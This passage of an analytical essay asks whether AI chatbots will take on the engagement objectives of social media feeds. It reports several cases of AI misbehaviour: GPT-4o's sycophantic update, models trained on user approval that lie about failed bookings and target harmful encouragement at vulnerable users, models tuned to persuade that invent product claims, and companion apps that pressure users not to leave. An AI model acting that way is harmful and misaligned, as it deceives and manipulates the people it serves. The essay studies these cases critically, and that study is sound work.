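Paid participants gave the models several minutes of attention, which campaigns struggle to get. Chen and colleagues measured the difficulty by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with their political chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations. When they offered $1 to anyone who took part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them, less than 1%, wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and change about 57,000 minds.

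The researchers estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But the comparison favours the chatbot. They assumed it would work as well on the public as on paid participants, while advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect outside the survey. That was the lowest guess from 12 experts they consulted. Using the median guess of 14% would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per person. The researchers also counted a change of opinion on one policy as a vote.

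In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and three co-authors expect most people to go on consuming little political news, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve at scale even if AI is everywhere. Their argument extends the case that feeds have little influence, and it is a good reason not to estimate AI's overall effect by multiplying a 13-point effect by the number of voters.

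It applies best to campaigns, which must find people and persuade them to start talking. Hundreds of millions of people already open a general-purpose chatbot every week, and some of them ask it about politics, so the company that runs it does not have to buy their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could influence public debate by deciding which positions its models will and will not argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them. Whether the company would want to do this depends on what it trains its models to achieve.

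## Whether chatbots inherit the engagement objective

A very persuasive chatbot may still serve its user. Someone who wants to quit smoking might ask a chatbot to argue them out of their next cigarette, and a more persuasive one would serve them better. Lessig's objection to feeds concerns whose ends they serve, so it extends to chatbots only if companies train or instruct them to pursue an end that users did not choose and that conflicts with their own.

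X has published the formula that ranks its feed, but no such formula exists for a conversational model. A model's objectives depend on how its developer trained it, and developers usually describe that training only in outline. The objectives also depend on how the developer earns money, because this affects what the developer will want from the next version.

### Approval as a proxy

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and its developer then trains it to be useful in conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this later stage for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, OpenAI rates them with several "reward signals", and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct,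 helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it.

OpenAI says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give being liked relative to being right, much as someone at Facebook decided how many likes a comment was worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. Honest criticism scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for likely approval, while praise scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has half the weight of quality, criticism has the higher total, 1.05 to 0.95. If the weights are equal, praise has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.3.

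A feed calculates scores like these whenever someone opens it, whereas a chatbot's developer uses them during training. Afterwards, the model tends to praise business plans, and nobody can tell from the conversation which weight caused this.

A thumbs-up, like a click, is a proxy. It records that someone liked a reply when they read it, usually before they acted on the advice. Someone may give a thumbs-up to financial advice that loses them their savings months later. But a rating is a deliberate answer to a question about quality, so it is closer to a stated preference than to viewing time. Platforms that try to improve their feeds by asking users what they like could therefore also collect approval before users know the consequences.

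### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

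In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later it published a more specific explanation. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and described no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

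User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy to check this. It followed the users' preference and later called this the wrong decision. Removing the ratings from training might therefore not have prevented the problem, because a company that chooses between versions by how much users like them can select a flattering model even if nobody trained it to flatter.

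The episode, which involved a deployed product, is good evidence that approval can pull a model away from what its users need, but poor evidence that OpenAI was pursuing engagement. Neither account suggests that the company wanted longer conversations, and within days it withdrew a version that its trial users had liked. Facebook, by contrast, protected its interactions measure for years after staff had warned about it. But GPT-4o's flattery was crude enough to provoke a public backlash, and OpenAI might have kept a subtler version that users liked just as much.

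OpenAI promised to start testing models for sycophancy before release, and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. Both changes would give users' approval less influence over what the company releases.

### Learning whom to flatter

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* shows what could happen if a developer relied on user ratings much more heavily. In this laboratory study, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

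The model became more harmful within a few rounds. When simulated users said they were tempted by drugs or violence and wanted encouragement, it learned to encourage them. In another setting, it had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, without users being able to see the failure. It learned to say the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

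The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic. Only 2% of the simulated users now rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rated it badly. The model learned to recognise the 2% from details about them, gave harmful encouragement only to them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. This strategy earns the most reward because it pleases both groups. It is hard to spot because almost every conversation looks fine. Two percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people.

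Paid raters give a model less opportunity to do this than users do, because users tell it about themselves. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made little difference, even when they were up to three-quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk people out of their trips instead. The trained models often scored normally on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

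This kind of flattery does not require a system to plan ahead. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulations of recommender systems, the system had to show people posts they disliked for a while before the strategy worked. Williams and colleagues used conversations of only one or two exchanges, and the model only had to please someone immediately. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model was not much more harmful. Most feeds are myopic, meaning that they optimise only for the next reaction. That is reassuring in a feed, but it would not stop a chatbot trained on approval from learning to flatter people.

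The study used simulated users, whom the researchers instructed to reward bad behaviour. They admit that one of their four settings is unrealistic. Nobody knows how many real people would give a thumbs-up to a reply encouraging them to take drugs, and companies combine ratings with other signals that would penalise it. The experiment shows that if a small group does rate replies this way, a model trained on those ratings can learn to identify them.

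### Models tuned to win customers and votes

A company can also train a model to please people other than its user. In another laboratory study, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about the news. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people who chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winning messages. In the version shown here, the models also learned to predict what the simulated audience thought of each message.

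| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

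Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model wrote that the case was made of silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. The simulated customers had no way to check, so an invented detail could persuade them as easily as a true one.

The paper's headline figures make the effect sound larger than it was. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Qwen made more misleading claims about products with almost no increase in sales, so more deception did not always accompany more success.

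The researchers also tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This suggests that training on a simulated audience can produce messages that work on real customers. It does not show that people preferred the pitches because of the false claims.

The models in these experiments are trained to serve the seller's or candidate's objective, and the reader is a target. Fung and Lessig imagined the same arrangement for Clogger. The experiments provide little evidence about how ChatGPT behaves towards its own users. But both models are free to download, so a marketing firm could train them this way whatever the large developers promise about their own products.

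### Flattery, trust and the wish to return

Commercial chatbots flatter people too, although it is unclear how much of this comes from training on approval and how much from the text the models first learned from. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven deployed models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

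That number is hard to interpret because the researchers chose only posts with a guilty verdict, so a model that answered at random would also have sided with about half the people who posted. Ordinary requests for advice provide clearer evidence. Human advisers who took a clear position endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models did so much more often. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, when they took a clear position. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the results describe models that companies have largely replaced.

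To measure the effect on people, the researchers used instructions to create two versions of GPT-4o. One treated whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other treated it as unreasonable and wrong. Each of 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own life with one version. GPT-4o was a deployed model, but its instructions were written for the experiment. The flattering version still endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots did.

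People who talked with the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% better, trusted it somewhat more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In a related experiment, telling people an AI had written the advice made them trust it less, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much.

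Some of these differences may come from the other chatbot, which condemned people whether they deserved it or not, and which many would rather not use again. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. "Dependence" in the title is also a strong word for what people said they would do after one conversation, since the researchers did not check whether anyone came back.

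Even so, the result suggests how a chatbot could end up with something like a feed's objective without anyone choosing it. If flattery makes people a little more likely to return, a company that compares versions by how much people use them will tend to keep the flattering ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its user trials looked at "usage patterns" as well as ratings.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

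Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character. They earn money from subscriptions, advertisements and paid extras, all of which benefit from longer use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and the rate rose above half in some of the longest.

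The researchers tested six deployed apps, with 200 goodbyes to each. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". The model exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret or a photograph, and some described the character grabbing the user's arm.

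| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Advertisements | Paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that an app's purpose affects its behaviour, since Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The comparison gives some support to this view, but it rests on one wellness app that differs from the others in many ways. Advertising alone does not explain the pattern, because apps with advertising had both the highest rates and the lowest rate above zero. The audit also does not show that any company trained its characters to try to keep users from leaving. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model that plays a jealous lover may beg someone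 to stay because lovers in fiction do. A company would still benefit from this effect if it noticed it and left it alone.

To test whether such replies keep people chatting, the researchers built their own companion and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes. When people said goodbye, the chatbot gave a randomly chosen reply. On average, those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages. Those told that the chatbot had one more thing to say before they left stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Guilt-inducing and possessive replies also kept people longer, but had less effect.

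People stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" message and partly out of anger after the pushier ones, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied after a manipulative message, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they were leaving. Measured by minutes and messages, these conversations would still count as a success. But the extra time was under a minute and a half, and the experiment cannot show whether such tricks create a lasting habit.

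A further experiment found that the same tactics made people more inclined to quit an app and to complain about it to others. This gives companies a reason to avoid the clumsier ones. However, De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing the appeal to curiosity, which was also the most effective tactic. Companies may therefore keep using the tactics that people don't notice, even if competition makes them drop the ones that people resent.

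Holding people's attention can create problems that engagement figures do not measure, as it did for Character.AI, the company behind the app in the table. The company built a large audience by letting anyone create a character, and investors once valued it at over $1 billion. It then faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used the app, and in late 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

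### Advertising beside the answer

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company said that advertisements do not influence the answers, and that it labels them and keeps them separate. It also said that it does not sell users' data to advertisers or let them see conversations. During the test it would show no advertisements to people it believed were under 18, or near subjects such as health and politics. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

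OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chose advertisements by the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and their past reactions to advertisements. More expensive subscriptions had no advertisements, and people on the free tier could turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

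OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. By 21 October, ChatGPT ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the annual rate at $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, compared with $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

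*OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes how OpenAI separates advertising from ChatGPT's answers. One system writes the reply. Another turns the conversation into search queries to find matching advertisements, and a language model trained for the purpose suggests candidates based on the chat. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the system interprets what a person wants over several messages and holds auctions between advertisers.

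If ads stay separate from answers, an advertiser can pay to appear under an answer but not to change it. That would prevent the outcome of Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, in which a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books got most people to choose one.

The separation does less to address how often people open the app, which matters because heavy use reduces profit under a flat subscription but can increase it under advertising. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each message costs the company one cent to answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages leaves it with $17, and one who sends 1,500 leaves it with $5. If a free user's messages each bring in two cents from advertising, 300 messages earn the company $3 after costs and 1,500 earn it $15.

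OpenAI's promise covers time spent but not other kinds of engagement, such as return visits or the number of messages, which may matter more to an advertising business built on conversations about what to buy. The promise is still meaningful, since Facebook and YouTube both used time as a goal. But people outside the company cannot see its reward signals or trial results, so they cannot check whether it keeps the promise.

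### Why a company might prefer short conversations

Subscriptions are the strongest reason to think chatbots will turn out differently from feeds. Lessig reportedly made this point in his Stanford lecture. A subscriber decides each month whether the service is worth the money. The company gains if they renew, but gains nothing from keeping them talking for another hour. It does best if they get what they came for quickly and remember that when they decide whether to renew.

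The argument is even stronger for tools that people use at work. A programmer wants to fix a fault in ten minutes, and a chatbot that stretched the job to an hour would lose users to one that didn't. Employers can also compare the results. A model that praises faulty code will please the programmer until the program fails, and then the model's developer loses a customer. Charging businesses by the amount of text a model processes creates some incentive for long answers, but those businesses see the bill and can switch to a cheaper supplier. OpenAI describes advertising as one part of its business alongside subscriptions, sales to companies and usage fees, so most of its products do not depend on holding anyone's attention.

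Developers have also published rules against the behaviour that earns reward. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude models should not encourage more engagement or reliance than is in a person's genuine interest. No large social media company has published an instruction of this kind for its ranking system, and a ranking formula could not follow one. A conversational model can follow one to some degree, and outsiders can test how well it does.

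However, a rule does not guarantee the behaviour. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company's reward signals and user trials favoured flattery.

Renewal is also a proxy. People may keep paying for a chatbot because it helps them, because it flatters them, or because they would miss it. So the subscription argument depends on what they are paying for. Someone who wants help with tax returns will judge the service largely by whether the returns are right. But people who subscribe to a companion are paying for the attachment, so the company will sell more subscriptions by deepening it. Replika had no advertisements when De Freitas and colleagues tested it, yet its characters answered nearly a third of goodbyes with some form of emotional pressure.

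General assistants fall between these cases, because the same person may ask ChatGPT about both a spreadsheet and a divorce. OpenAI said in 2025 that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started to ask for deeply personal advice. Users have few ways to check the answers to such questions, so their approval is weak evidence that the advice was good. Paying does not always remove the advertiser's interest, since people who pay for the Go plan still see advertisements.

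## How far the evidence from feeds carries over to more capable models

Lessig predicts that AI built to persuade will steer people as feeds do, only more effectively. Much of the evidence for this comes from software that ranks other people's posts, so the prediction depends on how similar chatbots are to feeds. Chatbots would need a similar objective that conflicted with users' interests about as often, and at least as much power to influence people. Users and competitors would also have to be about as bad at correcting them.

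### Two views of the comparison

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier on Security, March 2024), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI shares five features that made social media harmful: advertising, surveillance, virality, monopoly and lock-in (the difficulty of leaving a service). They predicted that AI companies would face pressure to put advertisements into conversations. Users would then struggle to tell whether a chatbot mentioned a product because it was a good answer or because the manufacturer had paid. ChatGPT now carries advertisements, but as far as outsiders can tell they do not influence its answers, so the more worrying part of the prediction has not come true there.

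Virality applies less well to chatbots, because a private conversation does not spread by itself. Schneier and Sanders's examples of virality are mostly AI text on social media, such as posts from more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to run on ChatGPT. Their argument is strongest on incentives. Sanders and Schneier (2025) write in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* that the companies behind free AI products have "every incentive to follow the same path as the social platforms", though they think governments and users can still prevent this.

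Others think the comparison misleads, because chatbots tend to bring people's views together rather than drive them apart. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, argues that some media, such as the printing press and social media, make people's pictures of the world diverge, while others, such as network television news, make them converge. A feed gives each person a different selection, but a language model gives roughly the same answer to everyone who asks the same question without much context. His example is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. It answered that she had not, which annoyed many of the conservatives in the discussion. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls language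 models "a technocratising force" because they return influence to experts.

Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested this idea using tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society. All the chatbots he tested nudged conversations away from extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. Even when they knew the user's politics, they still nudged committed partisans towards moderate positions on average, and they almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines. However, Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) cites reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to reinforce people's delusions. Matthews himself says sycophancy gives him the most doubt.

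The two sides are largely discussing different things. Schneier and Sanders describe what companies stand to gain, whereas Matthews and Burn-Murdoch describe how chatbots were behaving in early 2026. A company whose chatbot gives moderate answers now can still be one that will later earn more from something else. Giving everyone similar answers is also risky, because a single instruction from the company could slant them all the same way. Matthews accepts that a source many people share can be slanted. For example, when three networks dominated American television news, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for speaking up for the civil rights activists known as Freedom Riders.

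### Testing the four similarities

| What would have to be similar | What evidence from feeds shows about chatbots |
|---|---|
| Objective | Some support where income rises with use, little where people pay to get work done |
| Conflict with users' interests | Supports the general mechanism but not its size |
| Power to influence | Cannot settle it |
| Weak correction by users and rivals | Mostly fails to support it, though chatbots may hold people in other ways |

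Evidence from feeds can show how companies behave when they earn more from heavier use, though not what a chatbot's developer rewards in training. Both Facebook and TikTok weighed improvements for users against lost engagement. This evidence applies most directly to chatbots whose makers earn money the same way, and Meta is the closest case. In October 2025 it was about to start using people's conversations with its chatbot to target advertisements, and Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was not to use the chatbot. Kaffee and Pistilli (2025) point out that many people tell chatbots far more personal things than they put on Facebook. Meta therefore has a reason to want longer and more intimate conversations, but this does not show that it trains its chatbot to produce them.

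The same kind of conflict with users' interests should arise in more capable models, because Kleinberg and colleagues' point about the party guest and the crisps applies to any system that learns what people want from what they do. But the causes differ, so the size of the conflict on feeds is a poor guide to its size in chatbots. People mostly use feeds for leisure, and the typical failure is a lack of self-control. Someone scrolling at one in the morning often knows they would rather be asleep. Someone who gives an assistant a task can often see whether it succeeded, which should narrow the gap between what they do and what they want.

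In about half of ChatGPT use, however, people are asking for something like information or advice, according to an internal OpenAI study that Matthews cites. They often cannot judge the answers, so they may be content with bad ones. People can say in a survey that they regret an evening on TikTok, but they cannot report a mistake they have not noticed. The remedy that works best for feeds may therefore work worse for chatbots.

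Experiments on feeds measure only the effect of choosing among existing posts, so their weak effects offer little reassurance about the persuasive power of a model that can answer each objection as it comes. The persuasion experiments found large immediate effects, but only on people who had agreed to talk, whereas feeds show people posts they never asked for. Companies' interest in influencing people is also poor evidence that they succeed. Schneier and Sanders note that Uber and Procter & Gamble cut their digital advertising by hundreds of millions of dollars and said the cuts had no noticeable effect on sales.

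Chatbots may also affect people's moods and habits. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment, one of the largest causal tests of its kind so far, in which one group became lonelier and less satisfied with life than a control group, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the three researchers, suggested that some conversations may prolong brooding and leave people slightly less inclined to go out. This is direct evidence about chatbots, so it is more useful here than another study of Instagram.

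Chatbots also differ from feeds in that they influence people in private. In *LLMs Are Not Like Social Media*, Szczesny contrasts performing for an audience with a one-to-one exchange. Angry posts do well on feeds partly because they attract public comments and reshares, which a private reply cannot do. Findings about outrage on feeds are therefore a poor guide to chatbots.

On a feed, other people have a chance to correct a false belief, because strangers can reply to a false post and friends may notice what someone has started sharing. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, alleges in a lawsuit that Google's Gemini convinced him that federal agents were watching him, sent him to Miami's airport to destroy a truck, and then encouraged him to take his own life. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* reports that Google replied that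 the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. If the family is right, his delusion grew over about two months in messages written for him alone. Experiments on feeds were not designed to detect this kind of harm.

The comparison with feeds is weakest on how well rivals can act as a check. People stay on TikTok and Facebook partly because their friends are there, but a chatbot user can put the same question to two competing models within a minute. Lock-in could still develop, because an assistant that has learned someone's work, family and habits is hard to replace. Sanders and Schneier therefore want people to be able to take that information to a competitor. People who treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist might also find it harder to leave than a feed.

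### Feeds that generative models rank or fill

Some products already combine language models with ranking systems. Meta (2026) told investors in July that a language model analyses every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram for features such as topic and tone, and that its ranking systems can use the results. Zuckerberg has said that this will change what feeds do for people. In January, according to Fortune (2026), he predicted that Meta would soon understand users' "unique personal goals" and show them content that helps them improve their lives in the ways they want. On its first-quarter call, Meta (2026) contrasted this kind of understanding with "just looking at statistical patterns" of who engages with what.

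The gains Meta reports are still gains in engagement. In July it said that its largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%, with especially strong gains in reshares and time spent, which it called "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". Total time on Instagram had grown by at least 10% in a year. Zuckerberg had told the Los Angeles jury in February that he no longer set goals for time spent. His testimony and Meta's figures may both be true, since investors want such figures and an earnings call is not a list of training objectives. But the figures don't show whether anyone came closer to a personal goal.

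Meta has also added a page called "Your Algo", where Instagram users can write in ordinary language what they want to see. This gives the system their stated preferences, which a language model can interpret far better than older software could. Facebook has a similar tool, "Shape Your Feed", and Meta says that in early results over 80% of people who engage with it keep using it, although people who seek out such controls are probably unusual.

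A model that understands people better can help them pursue their own goals or keep them watching. Suppose it infers that a man is trying to drink less. The feed could stop showing him cocktail videos, or it could show them on the evenings when he is most likely to watch. The choice depends on what the company rewards the model for.

PPC Land reports that X still ranks posts by predicted engagement, although it adapted the transformer behind its feed from Grok-1, an earlier xAI language model. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the code that X released in 2025 and found that X used Grok to moderate and label posts as well as to rank them. The release did not include Grok's prompts or weights, so the objective was harder to see than a published formula suggests.

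Generated content would remove another limit on feeds, which is that an engagement ranking can currently pick only from what people have posted. Zuckerberg says Meta's image and video models will add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content". A platform could make fifty versions of a video, predict how long one viewer would watch each, show the one with the longest predicted time, and train the generator on the result. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion system chose among its own draft replies in much the same way. Zuckerberg called the new content "useful and engaging", but that does not establish that Meta trains its generators this way.

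OpenAI also tried a feed of generated video. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), it released the Sora app in September 2025 to capture the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that short videos attract. Six months later it announced that it was closing the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explains that Sora used a lot of scarce computing power and that OpenAI was prioritising business products. So a company can say it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and still build another product to win attention. The closure also suggests that, at least for now, an endless supply of generated video can cost more than it is worth.

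### Agents that choose for their users

An AI agent can serve someone else's ends without persuading anybody. If a person asks an agent to book a hotel, it may search hundreds and present two, or book one itself. The person may never learn which options it rejected, whereas a feed's user can keep scrolling to see more. For agents, the most relevant evidence from feeds therefore concerns ranking and hidden objectives, not changes of opinion.

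Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, it reads email, books travel, negotiates and pays, and also makes unprompted suggestions. It has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. PPC Land adds that it asks permission before spending money. In October, Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, as Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* reported.

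Meta says that Muse contains no advertising and that what people tell it does not reach the company's advertising systems. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, Meta acknowledges that it could technically access users' Muse data, although its policy forbids this. These promises cover advertising and data, but not what Meta rewards Muse for, such as a low price, a quick purchase or a user who comes back.

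Meta also sells agents to the businesses on the other side of the transaction. More than a million businesses use them each week to talk to customers or complete sales, and Zuckerberg expects businesses will increasingly pay only when Meta achieves results for them. A buyer's Muse agent might then negotiate with a seller's agent that earns Meta money only if the sale goes through. An estate agent acting for both buyer and seller has a similar conflict of interest, and in many places must disclose it.

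Rivals and sellers may provide some correction. A user can compare the hotel Muse picked with another agent's choice, though checking every purchase would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Some sellers refuse to deal with agents. The restaurant booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). This protects Resy from a rush of automated requests but also limits how widely an agent can search for its user.

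### What forecasters expected of elections

Forecasts about AI and elections partly test this kind of reasoning. Commentators expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", and experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). No such flood came, and Meta reported that AI-made political content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around that year's major elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the cases involved no attempt to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

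That failure counts against forecasts that took a larger supply of fakes to mean greater influence. It is weaker evidence about a machine like Fung and Lessig's Clogger, because hardly anyone had tried to win votes through tailored conversations at scale. The forecasters may also have expected the effects too soon. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth over $137 million before the November 2026 midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project called its figure "almost certainly" too low.

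Republican campaigns ran the great majority of these advertisements, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). Raw Story reports in *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) that most did not tell voters they used AI. One showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. But the spending total mainly shows that campaigns have adopted the tools. It does not show how many votes the AI-generated images changed, and airtime costs the same whether the footage was filmed or generated by AI.

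Between February and August, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, tested popular chatbots on common election falsehoods. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories, which agrees with Burn-Murdoch's results. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves. OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world.

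A newer form of influence works through the chatbots voters already use, so a campaign doesn't need to draw them to its own. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Xinhua reports that groups on both left and right now study what chatbots say about candidates and how to change it. If they succeed, a chatbot could give voters slanted answers even if the company that runs it doesn't want it to. Publishers similarly learned to write posts that Facebook's formula would rank highly.

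Democrats won both houses of Congress although Republicans had run most of the AI advertisements. That is weak evidence that the advertisements failed, because many things decide a national election and the advertisements may still have narrowed some Republican defeats. To estimate their effect, researchers would have to compare voters who saw them with similar voters who did not. The influence of chatbots would be harder to estimate, because only the users and the companies can read the conversations.

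## Finding out what a hidden objective is

Companies withhold several kinds of information that would help show what a feed or chatbot is for. Each kind needs a different remedy.

| What is hidden | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | How many likes a comment is worth | The current values |
| Training reward | How much a chatbot's developer counts users' approval | Records of how the developer trained the model |
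| Results of internal tests | What a TikTok safeguard did to daily use | Access to the results |
| An operator's instructions | An order to argue for a bridge toll | The text of the instructions |

You could not learn from TikTok's weights what the company found out by withholding a safeguard from 10% of its American users, or from the full details of how OpenAI trains its models that a campaign had told one of them to argue for the toll.

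### Inferring an objective from behaviour

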